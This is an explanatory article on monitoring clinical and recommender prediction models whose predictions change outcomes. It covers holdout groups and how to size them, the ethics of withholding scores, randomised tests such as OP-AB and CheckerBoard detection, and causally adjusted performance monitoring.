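outside drift = present outcome in the holdout group − outcome before deployment

Suppose the readmission rate was 14.4% before deployment, and is now 13.4% among exposed patients and 15.4% in the holdout group. Outside drift raised the rate by one percentage point and the model lowered it by two, which together appear as a one-point improvement. Comparing the two groups would also reveal harmful self-fulfilling predictions, such as those in the radiotherapy example.

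The hospital can also refit its model on the holdout group, whose outcomes show patients' risk under care without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against substituting exposed patients who went untreated, since doctors had reasons for not treating them.

### The size and cost of a holdout group

A larger holdout group produces a better model but leaves more people without its benefits. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

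k1 × n + k2(n) × (N − n)

where N is the number of people, n the number held out, k1 the average cost for a person without a score, and k2(n) the average cost for a person with a score trained on n people.

Suppose a perfect score would lower readmissions by two percentage points, and a score trained on n held-out patients leaves each patient it is used on with a risk 5/n higher than a perfect score would. For 100,000 patients, the best holdout size is √(100,000 × 5 / 0.02) = 5,000. Compared with using a perfect score for everyone, this leads to about 100 extra readmissions in the holdout group and 95 among the other patients. A holdout group of this size would also be large enough to estimate the model's two-point effect to within about one point. With four times as many patients, the best size only doubles, so the share held out falls from 5% to 2.5%.

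Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best holdout set would contain 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size seems to matter little. They lacked the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with the size of the holdout set.

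Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, for a population of N people, the total cost of refitting on holdout groups can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). The cost of never updating, or of refitting on exposed people, grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the population drifts and that a model's error disappears with enough data. If the model is too simple to fit the true risks, the holdout strategy's cost also grows in proportion to N, though they still expect it to be lower than the cost of the alternatives.

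### Interference between the groups

The comparison is biased if the model affects the holdout group indirectly. Doctors may learn which patients the model flags and treat similar patients in the holdout group the same way, which makes the model's effect look smaller than it is. If appointments are scarce, flagged patients may take those that held-out patients would have had, which makes the effect look larger. On a video service, creators may produce whatever the model promotes. Both groups then see the new videos, so the shift the model caused looks like outside drift.

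One remedy is to randomise whole hospitals instead of individual patients, so that no doctor treats both groups. But patients at the same hospital have similar outcomes. With 500 held-out patients at each of ten hospitals and a correlation of only 0.01 between patients at the same hospital, 5,000 patients provide about as much information as 835 independent ones. The chosen hospitals may also be unrepresentative.

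Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues draw a new holdout group for each update, which works if a score affects only one decision but can fail if the model's effects last. For example, a recommender may have been changing its viewers' tastes for years, so moving some of them to a holdout group today does not show what they would have wanted without the recommender.

### The ethical objection

Withholding a useful score is hard to reconcile with a doctor's duty to act in each patient's interest. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept that a holdout group may breach this duty, but argue that without one, the next model may underestimate the risk of the patients who most need treatment, which harms the whole population. Held-out patients can also still receive standard care and every treatment.

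Asking for volunteers would respect patients' autonomy better, but some groups volunteer more than others, so the refitted model might be less accurate for the rest. UK hospitals don't need a patient's consent to use a risk score, but Chislett and colleagues think withholding one may ethically require consent.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and call it an ethical imperative to consider a holdout group. Their argument assumes there is no good alternative, which is plausible when records don't show how a score influenced each decision, but less so when the hospital records a simple treatment such as a follow-up appointment, since causal methods can then adjust for it. They also accept that if leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, the hospital must accept a worse model. The objection to leaving people without a score is much weaker for a model that predicts clicks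 on advertisements.

### Randomising the predictions

A holdout group measures the effect of having a model at all. To find out whether predictions affect outcomes before training one, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, or OP-AB:

1. Toss a coin for each case and assign a prediction of "yes" or "no", ignoring the person's features.
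2. Let people act on the prediction and record the outcome.
3. Compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups using a chi-squared test, which measures whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a detection.

The coin toss matters because the patients an ordinary model flags are sicker than the others, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody acted on the predictions.

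Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is their difference. In the readmission example, random flags would give rates of 8.8% for flagged patients and 16% for the others, so N is about 160. But the formula sets the expected test result exactly at the threshold, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection needs about 330 patients per group. If the rates were 15% and 16%, even the original formula would require about 10,000 per group.

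Gower-Winter and Krempl tested OP-AB on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random. They treated left or right placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, placement had a significant effect on the men's pages (p = 0.014) but not on the women's (p = 0.87). They then repeated the test on 1,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes.

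| Sample size | Detections, men's pages | Detections, women's pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

They interpret the women's figures as false-alarm rates. This is partly circular, because they assumed that placement had no effect in the women's data only after the same test found none. The men's figures show how hard it is to detect a tiny effect on a rare outcome. Samples with equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks raised the detection rate at 1,000 cases to 23.4%, but a company would have to collect many more randomised cases to balance the data this way.

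OP-AB can also miss an effect that helps some people and harms others equally, because it compares only averages. Detecting an effect shows that predictions can change outcomes, but doesn't show that they caused a particular shift. The ethical objection is also stronger than for a holdout group, because people receive deliberately arbitrary predictions instead of none.

### Alternating the predictions

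Predictions can also change which cases arrive next. For example, a lender that approves one kind of applicant may attract more of them. CheckerBoard detection, from Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tests for this kind of feedback:

1. Divide a feature, such as income, into bands. Predict "yes" for one band and "no" for the next, and swap the predictions after every 1,000 cases.
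2. Within each trial of 1,000 cases, compare the first 100 with the last 100. For each class, calculate how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed.
3. After 100 trials, compare the two sets of changes using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection for that class.

If approval attracts similar applicants, whichever band the lender approves should gain applicants in each trial. An outside trend could produce the same pattern only if it reversed every time the lender swapped the predictions.

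The table gives detection rates from two sets of simulations. Strength is how much each matching prediction changes the weight of similar cases in later draws.

| Strength of feedback | Similar cases become rarer | Similar cases become more common, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Across all the experiments, between 0% and 20% of runs without feedback raised a false alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but 20% is far above the 1% that the threshold implies. This may be because the share of incorrect predictions falls whenever the share of correct ones rises, while the Mann–Whitney test assumes that the two sets are independent.

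The method generally worked well on simulated outside drift. It worked less well when sudden changes came more often than the swaps, and it can fail if a cluster of cases drifts from one band to another within a trial. It also has to detect feedback before the population settles, because a stable model no longer changes the distribution. An ordinary detector that monitors errors never detected the feedback, which didn't make the model less accurate.

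All of these tests used artificial feedback. When the researchers added it to real datasets, the method detected nearly all but the weakest feedback in data on water quality and loans. It failed at every feedback strength on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The method also requires a lender to knowingly make some wrong decisions.

### Choosing what to monitor

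If an organisation can't randomise predictions, it may still be able to adjust for their effects. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a readmission model that predicts each patient's risk with and without follow-up. They ask whether each prediction would be right if every patient received the treatment it assumes.

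In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 flagged patients have no follow-up appointment. If eight of them return, the hospital correctly estimates the risk without follow-up as 40%. When the chance of treatment varies between patients, the hospital weights each result by the inverse of the patient's chance of getting the treatment they got, much like the correction for uneven police patrols.

The adjustment removes bias but slows detection, because its estimate comes from only 20 patients and has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The 22% rate among all 200 patients is misleading but has a standard error of 3 points. Assigning follow-up by coin toss would leave 100 patients without it and reduce the standard error to 5 points, but would also cause about 16 extra readmissions a month.

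Adjusting ordinary records also requires two assumptions. Conditional exchangeability means that the records contain every reason for treatment that is also related to the outcome. If doctors skip follow-up for flagged patients who look well, and the records don't show this, perhaps only five of the 20 return, and the model wrongly appears to overestimate risk. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. The more closely doctors follow a model, the less likely positivity is to hold.

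Feng and colleagues compare three criteria, listed here with what each needs when doctors choose the treatment.

| Criterion | Requirements | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average accuracy of "high risk" and "low risk" predictions stays above a limit | Both assumptions, and an initial study of who gets treatment | Easy to interpret | Can miss a problem in a small group |
| The same, within chosen groups of patients | The same | Can find a problem confined to one group | Someone must choose the groups, and each extra test needs a stricter threshold |
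| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Conditional exchangeability only | Usually fastest in the simulations | An alarm may mean that the model was never well calibrated |

In the simulations, risk rose after the 500th case for some or all patients, and sequential tests monitored each criterion. The unadjusted method detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the accuracy it measured, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. The third criterion was consistently the best adjusted one. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, who were otherwise less common, and slowed it when the change affected the other patients. Feng and colleagues consider the third criterion with ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model, though the hospital might first have to recalibrate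 the model.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a hospital can still detect a change in a model's performance when some reasons for treatment are unrecorded, if the bias from those reasons stays constant over time. It also finds that doctors who trust a model too much may delay detection of its decline.

### Matching patterns to causes

If adjusted accuracy stays the same while raw accuracy falls, treatment probably explains the fall. If the hospital has a holdout group, it can compare each group with that group's earlier results. Several causes can act at once, so the table gives only the most likely explanation for each pattern.

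| Exposed group | Holdout group | Likely cause | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes equally | Outside drift | The same change at hospitals that never used the model |
| Changes | Stays the same | Induced shift | The change also appears when randomly chosen held-out people start to receive predictions |
| Changes | Changes in the same direction, but less | Outside drift and induced shift, or interference | The difference persists when whole hospitals are randomised |
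| Stays the same | Gets worse | Outside drift that the model's benefits offset | Exposed patients at high risk get more treatment, and a trial shows that it works |
| Changes soon after deployment | Changes soon after deployment | Interference, or another policy that began at the same time | Whether the change appears at hospitals with the other policy but no model |
| Differs from the holdout group before deployment | Differs from the exposed group before deployment | Faulty randomisation or chance | An audit of how the hospital assigned people, and a new random assignment |
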